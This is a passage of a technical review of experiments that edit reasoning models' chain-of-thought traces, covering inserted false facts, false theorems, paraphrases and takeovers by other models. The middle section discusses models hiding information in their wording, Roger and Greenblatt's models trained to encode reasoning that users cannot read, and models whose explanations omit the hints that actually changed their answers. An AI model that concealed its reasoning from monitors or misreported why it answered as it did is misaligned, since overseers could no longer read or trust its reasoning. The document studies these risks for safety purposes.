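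| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 97.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.5 | 97.0 | 99.1 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 98.0 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 90.4 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 90.0 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 99.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
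| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Average, false fact | 96.1 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 93.5 | 96.6 |
| Average, correct step | 96.0 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 |

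In mathematics and science, the average score after a false fact is within a percentage point of the average after a correct step at all three positions. The falsehood therefore explains little of the low scores in science.

Logic is the exception. Average success there is about 2 points lower after a false fact than after a correct step when the cut is at 0.1 or 0.5, and 0.7 points lower at 0.9. The drop is largest for the smallest model, from 74.0% to 65.5% with the cut at 0.5. Some larger models rarely fail after a correct step but fail several times as often after a false fact. With an early cut, the failure rate rises from 0.7% to 3.1% for the 14B distillation and from 0.4% to 1.9% for the 32B distillation.

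Logic puzzles may be more vulnerable because they list given conditions, and an invented sentence that starts with "Given that" can be mistaken for one of them. But wrong steps lower the logic scores by the same amount, so the damage may not depend on the general form of the claim. A correct step may also help more in logic than elsewhere.

The trace lengths are more informative. Most models' traces grew by about 11% to 22% after a false fact, and all nine models' traces grew more than they did after a wrong step, though often by only a percentage point or two. This may be because general claims take more work to dismiss, or because a wrong step often contains something the model can reuse, such as a correctly set-up equation, while an irrelevant lemma leaves all the work to do.

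### A false equation from the problem's author

The phrase "I remember that" presents a falsehood as the model's own memory. In one test, Aravindan and Kejriwal instead attributed a false equation to the problem's author and placed it directly after the correct one. They describe this as a test of whether models put an expert's assertion above logical truth.

Ten of the 13 models lost no more than 4 points when the false sentence was added. Three of those ten scored slightly higher with it than without it, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90% to 73%, which accounts for nearly half of the small average drop. Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B each lost 7 points.

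DeepSeek v3.2 was given a sentence stating that the author thought two-thirds of 2,100,000 was 4,018,377. It called this clearly incorrect and continued with the correct value, 1,400,000. Ministral 3B did worse on a question about how much more candy one child has than another. The supplied solution had already reached the answer, 14 − 12 = 2, but the added sentence gave the result as 4, and the model answered 4.

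A third case is more ambiguous. Ministral 8B read a problem in which someone does 30 squats and plans to "increase my number of squats by 5 more than the previous day". The supplied solution added 5 each day to reach 45, and the inserted sentence claimed that 40 + 5 = 4. The model didn't use the 4, but it took the daily increase itself to grow by 5 and answered 60. Aravindan and Kejriwal treat this as a failure in which the false equation disrupted the model's understanding of the problem. However, the problem can be read either way, and the false equation may only have prompted the model to reconsider the wording.

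The test can't show that authority caused the errors. In the candy problem, the false 4 was also the last number in the text, so the model may have copied the most recent result. To tell deference to authority from copying, the researchers would need to add the same false equation with no author or attribute it to a classmate.

### False theorems from the user

Models are much more easily misled when a user asks them to prove something false. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested ten models on 504 false statements based on mathematics competitions held in 2025. GPT-5-mini was given each original problem with its solution and used them to write a plausible but demonstrably false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined the statements. For example, a problem about finding the difference between the largest and smallest possible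 areas of a hexagon became a request to prove that this difference is 40.

GPT-5 did best, but still tried to prove the false statement 29.0% of the time, compared with 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have lower rates, since models that were better at math were generally harder to mislead in this study.

On the proof problems, most models accepted false statements much more often when they could not solve the original problem. GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. For Qwen3-235B, the rates were 55.6% and 83.5% respectively. In the seven-edit benchmark, every model had already solved every problem, so the results may understate the harm a false lemma does on a problem the model finds hard.

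Whether a problem asks for a proof or a final answer may also matter. Petrov and colleagues compared the two kinds of problem, matched for difficulty. Most models accepted more false statements in the proof problems, but Grok 4 and both DeepSeek models accepted more in the final-answer problems. The mathematics problems in the seven-edit benchmark all have numerical answers, which give a model an easy way to detect an error.

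A model can ignore a false lemma in its trace and still solve the problem, but when the statement it is asked to prove is false, it has to refuse the task or change it. This difference must explain some of the gap between near-perfect recovery and a 29% failure rate.

### The user's falsehood and the model's own

In a more direct comparison, Petrov and colleagues also had the user ask the model to propose a new theorem. They replaced the model's reply with a false theorem from their benchmark, and the user then asked the model to prove it. Models tried to prove the false theorem more often when it appeared as their own reply than when it came from the user, by up to 15.6%.

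This suggests that models accept statements that appear to be their own at least as readily as a user's. But the false theorem was in an earlier reply, not in the reasoning trace, and the user's request to prove it also implied that it was true. The researchers acknowledge that the setting is artificial.

*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), by contrast, found that false claims in the reasoning trace had little effect on the answer. It corrupted claims about functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. The log-probability of the answer fell by at most 0.0092, so the probability itself fell by less than 1% of its value. The answer was more sensitive to the same kind of information in the input. However, swapping the entire trace changed about 30% of previously correct answers.

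Both results fit the pattern of the author's false equations, which probably did little harm because the correct equations were still there. A corrupted claim in a chemistry trace leaves the correct molecule in the prompt, and the nine-times lemma did not change the question. In the theorem-proving test, the model saw only the false version of the statement, regardless of who appeared to have written it.

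Telling a model to check for errors may also work better on a user's claims than on its own. When Petrov and colleagues told models to validate the problem before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted false theorems 34.1% less often. Yang and colleagues told models to look for mistakes in their reasoning, but this changed almost nothing. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. DeepSeek's improvement also came mostly from solving the intended problem without pointing out the error.

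Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models and found that the hints reliably changed the outputs. They then asked the models to explain the changed answers. For the most extreme hints, more than 90% of the explanations didn't mention the hint and gave unrelated reasons. This doesn't contradict the high recovery rates after false facts, because a hint can point straight to an answer, while a lemma has to be applied first. But it does mean that a model may have used a false lemma even if it never mentions it, which makes false statements in a trace harder to study.

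There is little evidence on false general claims inside a reasoning trace. It comes mainly from one benchmark. Nobody is reported to have checked the benchmark's statements, and the model could reject its printed example by rereading the question. The other studies used false equations, hints, claims about single molecules, or theorems in a chat. A better experiment would place one false lemma that meets the three conditions above, in the same words, in the user's question, in an earlier reply and in the reasoning trace. With a true lemma in each position for comparison, it could measure how much a model's acceptance of a lemma depends on who appears to have stated it.

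## Paraphrases

A fabricated lemma can mislead a model because it is false, but a paraphrase is meant to change only the wording of the reasoning, not whether its statements are true. If a model does worse after a paraphrase, it is reacting to the wording, unless the paraphrase changed the meaning by mistake. Researchers use paraphrases to test two different ideas about wording.

### Hidden information and style

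According to the hidden-information hypothesis, a model's choice of words encodes information that a human reader can't see. For example, the model might write "Let N be the number" when it expects a small answer and "Call the number N" when it expects a large one, then use the clue twenty steps later. A paraphraser who doesn't know the code will scramble it, and the model will lose any benefit the code gave it.

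The style hypothesis is that a language model tends to continue a text in the style it began in. If the trace so far is hesitant and full of checks, more checks are likely to follow, and if it reads like a textbook solution, the rest is likely to as well. Rewording can therefore change how carefully the model works, even if the paraphrase keeps all the information and the original wording contained no hidden message.

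Both hypotheses allow a paraphrase to lower accuracy, so a drop can't decide between them. Their other predictions differ.

| | If wording carries hidden information | If the model depends on style |
|---|---|---|
| How far accuracy can fall | Roughly to the level without reasoning | No fixed limit, and a more careful style could raise it |
| When the harm is greatest | When the paraphrase covers a lot of text that the model still needs | When the model still has a lot to write |
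| How the model continues | In its usual style | In the style of the paraphrase |
| Accuracy of a model trained to write in the paraphrased style | Stays low | Recovers, if the new style leaves room for checking |

Unchanged accuracy counts against both hypotheses, at least for the model and problems tested.

### The 2023 test

Lanham and colleagues ran the original paraphrase test on the same assistant they used for their test with inserted mistakes. They worried that training might have led it to hide information. Training on human feedback rewards correct answers but may also favour short ones, which would reward a model for packing more reasoning into fewer words. Training might also teach a model to disguise reasoning that would lower its reward.

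A language model reworded the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. The assistant continued the reasoning from each reworded beginning and gave an answer. The researchers did not show the paraphrasing model the question, so that it would not steer the reasoning towards the right answer. They also did not reword the complete trace, because its last sentences almost always state the answer, which the assistant would have repeated.

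When the researchers paraphrased a model's reasoning, its accuracy closely matched its accuracy with the original wording on almost all tasks, however much of the reasoning they reworded. They concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to encode the information responsible for the gains from reasoning.

The test could detect hidden information only where reasoning improved accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy by less than five points on every task except the algebra questions in AQuA, so destroying a hidden code could have lowered it by no more than that. The evidence therefore comes mainly from AQuA.

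The paraphrases may also have changed too little of the text. In the printed example, which compares light and sound, the only change to one sentence is a deleted comma. Because the assistant wrote the rest of the trace itself, it could also have put some hidden information back.

In a footnote, Lanham and colleagues mention that a cautious or thoughtful manner might itself lead a model to better answers, an idea close to the style hypothesis. They cite earlier evidence against it but didn't test it themselves. Their null result is weak evidence about today's reasoning models, because the traces were short and the ones printed in the paper contain no self-checking that a paraphrase could remove.

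### How much a paraphrase can erase

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained language models to encode intermediate reasoning steps in text in a way users could not understand, which improved the models' performance. They argue that as models get stronger, this behaviour becomes more likely to arise without deliberate training.

They also tested paraphrasing as a defence. Under the right conditions, it limited even the best encoding schemes they had built to 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte is about a thousand characters of English, and 3 bits are enough to distinguish eight possibilities.

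How tight that limit is depends on the length of the trace. Naming one of five answer options takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, more than a 500-character trace could carry at this rate. A 30,000-character trace from a reasoning model could carry 90 bits, enough for several intermediate results. The limit applies only to the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt built, and a code that arose during training might survive rewording better or worse.

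### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Rewording a trace before the model continues from it removes any hidden information, but also exposes the model to an unfamiliar style. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* ("scratchpad" means the trace), a 2025 study by Fabien Roger, avoids the change in style by training a model to write in the paraphrased style from the start.

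Roger took 10,000 correct traces on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet been trained to reason at length, on the paraphrases and another on the original traces. If the original traces worked because their wording carried a code that paraphrasing removed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

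On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two copies had very similar accuracy. Training on empty traces gave poor results, and so did training the model to count from 1 to 3,000 before it answered. The traces therefore helped, and not only by giving the model extra tokens in which to compute.

In the online discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger turned the small gap between the copies into a rough upper limit. Suppose that paraphrasing broke a fraction $b$ of the links between wording and later reasoning, and that accuracy fell by $g$ points. If the loss is proportional to the fraction broken, hidden information was worth

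$$h = \frac{g}{b}$$

Roger read the paraphrases and judged that they had broken at least 20% of the links. So $h$, the contribution of hidden information, is at most five times the gap, or about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Reasoning as a whole contributed more than 50 points. A 5-point gap in a newer model would worry him much more, because by the same calculation hidden information could contribute up to 25 points.

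The 20% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Roger acknowledges that the loss may not be proportional. Chance adds further uncertainty. With 1,500 answers per copy, the standard error of the difference between two independent accuracies can be as much as 1.8 points, and the calculation multiplies this by five. Allowing two standard errors would raise the limit from 7 to about 25 points. Even then, at least half of the benefit would come from reasoning that people can read.

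One commenter objected that a consistent paraphraser could preserve a code. Suppose a model always writes an equation after a numbered list. If the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one, the new model can learn that an equation follows bullets. To break the link, the paraphraser has to use one kind of list everywhere or choose at random. Roger's paraphraser had instructions to standardise the text and sampled with some randomness, and he thinks this broke a decent share of such links.

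He also tried paraphrasing the traces in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent. The results were slightly worse, especially for smaller models. This would be expected if the less consistent paraphrases destroyed more of a code, but also if an uneven style is harder to learn.

Even a good paraphrase would preserve codes in the meaning of the text, which worry Roger more than codes in the wording. In the puzzle about the two-digit number, a model could convey something by testing 23 instead of 41, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the 23. The traces in his study also came from mathematics problems with a generous length limit, where a model has little reason to compress or conceal its reasoning. The study is good evidence that an early version of one 2025 model did not depend heavily on coded wording in mathematics. It can't rule out such dependence in stronger models,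 which concerned Roger and Greenblatt most.

Roger also briefly tried paraphrasing each paragraph as the model wrote it, but this seemed to distract the model. Asking it to divide its reasoning into blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered accuracy on MATH by 7%, so an unfamiliar format can lower accuracy by itself. To avoid this, he suggested first training a model on its own traces divided into marked chunks, and then paraphrasing the chunks.

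### How the benchmark's paraphrases changed the style

The seven-edit benchmark has no such training step, so the tested models had to continue reasoning written in a style they had not learnt. Its paraphraser, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, was given the problem, whereas the paraphraser in the 2023 test was not. Von Recum and colleagues told it to preserve all the information and the order of the steps, and to make each step follow naturally from the ones before, with no logical gaps. The second instruction could easily lead a paraphraser to smooth over hesitations and false starts.

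The printed example comes from the two-digit puzzle. The original raises the option of writing the number as 10a + b, then the question of whether there is a simpler way, followed by "Let me see." The paraphrase introduces the letter N, mentions 10a + b and states that N can be used directly. It keeps all the mathematics but settles the question of a simpler way, which the original left open.

The classifier flagged doubt in 6.8% of the paraphrases' sentences and 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote next, about half the baseline of 15.3%. The models thus expressed doubt almost as rarely as the paraphrases did, as the style hypothesis predicts. Some flagged sentences are false alarms, so genuine doubt may have fallen by more than half.

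The loss of accuracy also follows the pattern the style hypothesis predicts. For each insertion point, the next table shows how many percentage points lower the success rate in mathematics was after a paraphrase than after a correct added step. The correct added step again serves as the baseline in place of the missing unedited restart.

| Model | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
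| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.1 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 18.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.7 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.6 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
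| QwQ-32B | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Average | 9.5 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The average loss is close to proportional to the share of the trace that the model still has to write. For an insertion point $t$, the formula

$$\text{loss} \approx 10.6 \times (1 - t)$$

gives 9.5, 7.4, 5.3, 3.2 and 1.1 points. If wording carried information that the model needed, rewording more of the trace should have destroyed more of it. The hidden-information hypothesis isn't quite excluded, because a model that has nearly finished may no longer need the information. But it would have to explain why losing the wording of the first tenth is so costly.

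It would also have to explain why EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B lose essentially nothing. Size isn't the reason, since the 32B distillation loses 15.6 points. The difference may come from training. Five of the six models with clear losses learnt to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they may depend more on that particular way of writing, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

### Shorter traces, or a measurement problem

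A paraphrase shortened the traces of seven models and greatly lengthened those of Nemotron and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. But Phi-4's traces were about 15% shorter after a paraphrase than after an added correct step, so Nemotron is the only real exception.

The shortening may be partly an artefact of how it was measured. Von Recum and colleagues measured length after removing the inserted text. For most edits that text is a single step, but for a paraphrase it could be the whole rewritten part of the trace, and they don't specify which. If they removed all of it, a model that wrote as much as before would appear to have shortened its trace by 10% with the cut at 0.1 and by 90% with the cut at 0.9. The average over the five insertion points would be 50%, close to the seven models' measured average of 46%.

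One sentence in the paper counts against this explanation, because it reports that traces became 59% to 61% shorter with the cut at 0.1, where removing the rewritten text could account for only about 10 percentage points. But the sentence gives this figure for "four out of five models", and the benchmark has nine, so it may describe an earlier version of the experiment. Until someone clarifies the measurement, it is uncertain whether models stop too early after a paraphrase.

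### Separating the two kinds of trace from inside the model

Von Recum and colleagues also looked for signs of each edit in the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They took 600 unedited traces, cut at random points, and 600 traces with a given edit. They added a blank line to the end of each trace, ran the model on the resulting text and recorded the last token's activations in every layer. This gives one list of numbers, $r$, per trace and layer.

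For each layer, they then trained a linear classifier. It multiplies every number in $r$ by a learnt weight, adds the results and predicts that the trace contains the edit if

$$w \cdot r + b > 0$$

They trained the classifier on 960 traces and tested it on the other 240. Its accuracy on paraphrases reached 0.996 in the later layers, or one mistake in 240. Most other edits were much harder to detect this way.

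The paper interprets this as evidence that models represent their own reasoning differently from the same reasoning in another style, and suggests that they may prefer their own. The first claim is reasonable, but the classifier provides no evidence of a preference. It shows only that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, and activations depend on the text that produced them. A paraphrase changes the whole text, while most other edits change one step, so paraphrases should be the easiest to separate.

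All the paraphrases also came from one model, Qwen, which always chose its most probable next token, so they probably share a recognisable style. A classifier that counted words might detect them almost as well as the original classifier, which uses activations. Comparing the two would show whether the activations add anything. Testing the original classifier on paraphrases by a different writer would show whether it had learnt to recognise other writers' text in general or only Qwen's. Finding out whether models notice a paraphrase, in the sense of behaving differently because of it, requires a different kind of test.

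### Does lost doubt cause the lost accuracy?

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the drop in doubt. The drop in doubt is well supported, but they infer that it caused the mistakes because the two occurred together, and a paraphrase changes much more than doubt.

Paraphrasing may change the content of the reasoning. The judge model, GPT-5.1, rejected between 2% and 8% of the sampled paraphrases, depending on the subject. The researchers examined the rejected paraphrases and found that intricate arguments in mathematics and logic sometimes lost a nuance. Even if every rejected paraphrase in mathematics turned a success into a failure, the success rate would fall by only about 7 points, whereas four of the models lost between 15 and 19 points with an early cut. With a sample of 100, the true share of altered paraphrases could be higher, but it is unlikely to exceed 14%.

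The science results make changed content an even less likely explanation. The judge rejected only 2% of the science paraphrases, yet with an early cut the average success rate was about 12 points lower after a paraphrase than after a correct step, a bigger drop than in mathematics. However, the judge checked whether the steps were logically equivalent, so it may well have passed paraphrases like the one that settled the model's open question.

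Format and general manner are harder to rule out as explanations, because the paraphrases changed the layout, symbols and opening phrases as well as the expressions of doubt, throughout the text before the cut. Roger's experiment with blocks shows that a change of format alone can lower accuracy.

The test with an added "Wait" gives the doubt explanation little support. After a paraphrase, adding "Wait" produced a gain of only 3 points with an early cut and 0.2 points with a late one. It helped just as much after an early Wikipedia paragraph, which increases doubt, so the gain doesn't seem to come from restoring something the paraphrase had removed. But the small gain doesn't refute the explanation, because one "Wait" may prompt only a single check, while a paraphrase lowers doubt for many sentences.

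Comparing the models could provide a better test. Among the seven models with shorter traces, those whose traces shrank more tended to lose more accuracy (correlation about 0.66), which fits the idea that models stop too early. Seven models provide only weak evidence, though, and Nemotron still doesn't fit. QwQ-32B lost no accuracy, so if its doubt also fell by half, a loss of doubt isn't enough to cause mistakes. The paper breaks doubt down by edit and by model but not by both at once, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

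In Anthropic's printed examples, the paraphraser kept the self-checks but turned them into stock phrases. Where Claude had written that it would double-check a calculation, the paraphrase has "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." The calculation was right, so the paraphrase had introduced a false statement. Even so, the model trained on such text did about as well as the one trained on the originals. One would expect this if the presence of checking matters more than its wording, although training a model on a style is very different from inserting that style into its reasoning partway through a problem.

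Dependence on style explains the benchmark's results better than hidden information does. The loss of expressions of doubt in paraphrasing is plausibly part of that dependence, but no experiment has yet isolated its effect.

### A paraphrase that keeps the doubt

An experimenter could isolate the effect of doubt by varying it separately from the rest of the wording. This takes four versions of the same trace up to the cut: the original, the original without its doubt expressions, a paraphrase that keeps every doubt expression, and a paraphrase without them.

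To make the paraphrase that keeps doubt, the experimenter would replace each doubt expression with a numbered placeholder, have a language model reword the text in between, and put the expressions back. Step 2 of the puzzle trace would then give these versions:

- **Original:** "Putting the 5 in front adds 500, so the new number is 500 + N. Wait, is that right? 23 would become 523, so yes."
- **Original, doubt removed:** "Putting the 5 in front adds 500, so the new number is 500 + N. 23 would become 523."
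- **Paraphrase, doubt kept:** "The leading 5 contributes 500, which makes 500 + N. Wait, is that right? For 23 the result is 523, so yes."
- **Paraphrase, doubt removed:** "The leading 5 contributes 500, which makes 500 + N. For 23 the result is 523."

The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of the harm | Original, doubt removed | Paraphrase, doubt kept | Paraphrase, doubt removed |
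|---|---|---|---|
| Lost doubt | Less accurate | No change | Less accurate |
| Other changes of style or format | No change | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Changed content | No change | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Hidden information in the other wording | No change | Less accurate | Less accurate |

If $a$ is accuracy, the average effect of removing doubt is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_{\text{orig, kept}} - a_{\text{orig, removed}}) + (a_{\text{para, kept}} - a_{\text{para, removed}})\bigr]$$

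Suppose the success rate is 99% for the original wording with doubt, 90% for the original wording without doubt, 96% for the paraphrase with doubt and 81% for the paraphrase without doubt. Removing doubt would then lower the success rate by 9 points in the original wording and 15 in the paraphrase, an average of 12. Paraphrasing would lower it by 3 points with doubt kept and 9 with doubt removed, an average of 6. Removing doubt would therefore have the larger effect. Making both changes would lower the rate by 18 points, more than the 12 points expected from adding the effects of each change made alone (9 and 3).

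The last three rows of the table have the same predictions, so telling them apart requires extra versions of the experiment. To guard against changed content, the experimenter could discard every paraphrase that a judge or a human reader rejects. To separate style from hidden information, the paraphraser could imitate the tested model's style, including its layout and usual openings. This would leave the style nearly unchanged but still scramble any code hidden in the choice of words.

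Removing doubt can change the content. If a trace contains an error followed by "Wait, no, that should be a minus", deleting the doubt and the correction leaves the error in place, so the experiment becomes a test of a wrong step. The experimenter should therefore remove only doubts that ended in confirmation, like the one in step 2. The experimenter should also measure doubt in the continuations, because a model might start questioning itself again soon after the cut. In that case, equal accuracy would show only that the edit had failed to suppress doubt.

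## Continuation by another model

Unlike a paraphrase, a continuation by another model adds new content to the trace, though usually content meant to be correct. The term "continuation" covers three experiments that test different things.

Suppose a model has written steps 1 and 2 of the trace for the two-digit puzzle. A second model could write step 3, 500 + N = 9N − 12, after which the first model resumes. This tests whether a model can continue its own work after another model has written a step in the middle. The second model could instead finish the puzzle itself, which tests whether the trace is portable, meaning that steps 1 and 2 contain what a different model needs to continue. Or a strong model could write the first steps for a weak one that can't solve the puzzle alone, which tests whether the weak model can build on those steps.

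Each experiment needs its own baseline. When a step from another model is inserted into a trace, the baseline is the same model restarted from the unedited trace. When a second model continues the first model's trace, the baseline is how well the second model does from its own trace. When a weak model receives help, the baseline is how often it succeeds without help.

### A foreign author on easy problems

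Correct reasoning written by another model rarely stops a model from solving a problem it can already solve. In von Recum and colleagues' benchmark, most models almost always solved the mathematics problems after a correct step by another model.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, used longer stretches of text from another model. They tested 15 open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On problems that a model had solved in all eight of its attempts, they started its trace with part of another model's trace and let the original model finish. Every model succeeded between 98.1% and 99.7% of the time. Continuing another model's reasoning evidently does little harm to accuracy when the reasoning is sound and the problem is easy. The test can't show whether the other model's text helps, because the models already solved these problems every time without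 it.

### Takeovers

Von Recum and colleagues also cut one model's trace 30% of the way through, made an edit and had a different model continue from there. The table gives majority robustness in percent.

| Trace finished by | Started by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Started by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Started by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
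| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

The result depends almost entirely on which model finishes the trace. QwQ-32B reached 97.1% when it continued the 1.5B model's traces. The 1.5B model reached only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, barely more than the 65.3% it reached from its own. Changing the model that started the trace changed a given finisher's score by at most 3.2 points.

QwQ-32B failed on 0.7% of problems when it continued its own traces and on 2.9% when it continued the 1.5B model's, so even a strong model probably fails more often when it starts from a weak model's trace. But the Llama distillation did as well from QwQ-32B's traces as from its own, so there is no sign that continuing another model's trace is harmful in itself.

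This is weaker evidence of portability than it seems. Every model had already solved every problem, so a model could ignore the inherited 30% and start again. The finishing model also had to deal with the edit, so the test doesn't separate portability from recovery. The paper doesn't name the subject or the edits behind these figures, but the 1.5B model's 65.3% is close to its scores in logic and far below its scores in mathematics.

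*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested takeovers on problems that the models could not always solve. It used all 5,000 MATH test problems and four non-reasoning models. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B wrote complete solutions. Two smaller models from the same families, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, then finished truncated versions of both models' solutions.

Lu and colleagues chose the cuts by the starting model's confidence instead of by length. Let $\ell_i$ be the log-probability that the model gave to its $i$-th token, which is close to 0 when the model was confident and strongly negative when it was not. They cut at the first token $k$ for which

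$$|\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_k| \ge \alpha \, |\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_n|, \qquad \alpha \in \{0.25, 0.5, 0.75\}$$

(The paper prints the condition without absolute values, but then the first token would almost always satisfy it.) Routine algebra adds little to the sum, because the model gives its tokens high probability. A cut at 0.5 therefore falls where half of the model's uncertainty has accumulated, which may be well before or after the middle of the text.

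The next table gives accuracy in percent. On their own, Gemma-3-4B scored 68.1% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 60.8%.

| Started by | Finished by | Finisher alone | Cut at 0.25 | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

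Lu and colleagues conclude that continuing another model's reasoning works best within a model family and often fails across families. Their main example is Gemma-3-1B, which scored only 36.2% when it continued from an early cut in Llama's reasoning, far below the 60.8% that Llama-3.1-70B scored alone. But Gemma-3-1B scores almost the same alone, so the Llama text neither helped nor harmed it. The clearest losses relative to the continuing model's own accuracy were Llama-3.1-8B's after an early cut, 4.2 points when Gemma started the reasoning and 5.6 when the larger Llama model did.

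Being from the same family seems to help a little. Relative to the finisher's own accuracy, same-family takeovers did about 2 points better on average than cross-family ones at the first two cuts, but no better at the last. The starting model mattered far more. At the last cut, a start by Gemma-3-4B raised the two finishers' accuracy by 19 and 16 points, while a start by Llama-3.1-70B raised it by 6 and 2.

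The accuracies are a safer guide than the paper's measure of relative gain. That measure is +0.32 when Llama-3.1-8B continues Gemma's reasoning from the earliest cut, even though the resulting accuracy of 43.6% is lower than either model's alone.

Two features of the experiment may explain the losses. Lu and colleagues put the unfinished solution in the user's message, after the question, so the finisher may not have treated it as its own work. They also kept solutions that were heading for a wrong answer, and there were many of these because the starting models got 32% and 39% of the problems wrong. In the swap test, by contrast, every original trace had led to the right answer.

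### Distraction by another problem

Li and Goyal's main experiments cover two extremes, text that misleads a model and text that should help it. For the misleading text, they kept between 0% and 80% of a model's trace for a problem it had solved. They then added a short transition beginning with "Wait" and the first fifth of a trace that the same model had written for a different problem. A model that continues from the added text will answer the wrong question, so nobody has to check whether the edit is misleading.

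The main results in mathematics cover 200 problems that each of the 15 models solved in all eight attempts. The table gives recovery rates in percent, averaged over the insertion points unless noted otherwise. "Own score" is a model's average on five mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns give results from the test of help, which the five strongest models did not take.

| Model | Own score | Recovery, maths | Recovery, maths, distraction first | Recovery, coding | Success with help, common problems | Success with help, own list |
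|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 | 40.6 | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 81.4 | 65.5 | 56.1 | 8.7 | 35.0 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 88.0 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 3.4 | 27.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3 | 82.4 | 61.5 | 65.1 | 4.1 | 29.8 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 78.2 | 5.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 77.4 | 6.1 | 29.9 |
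| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | – | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 74.9 | 9.1 | 20.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 40.7 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 67.6 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 47.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 46.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 | 68.0 | 59.6 | – | – |
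| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 43.0 | – | – |

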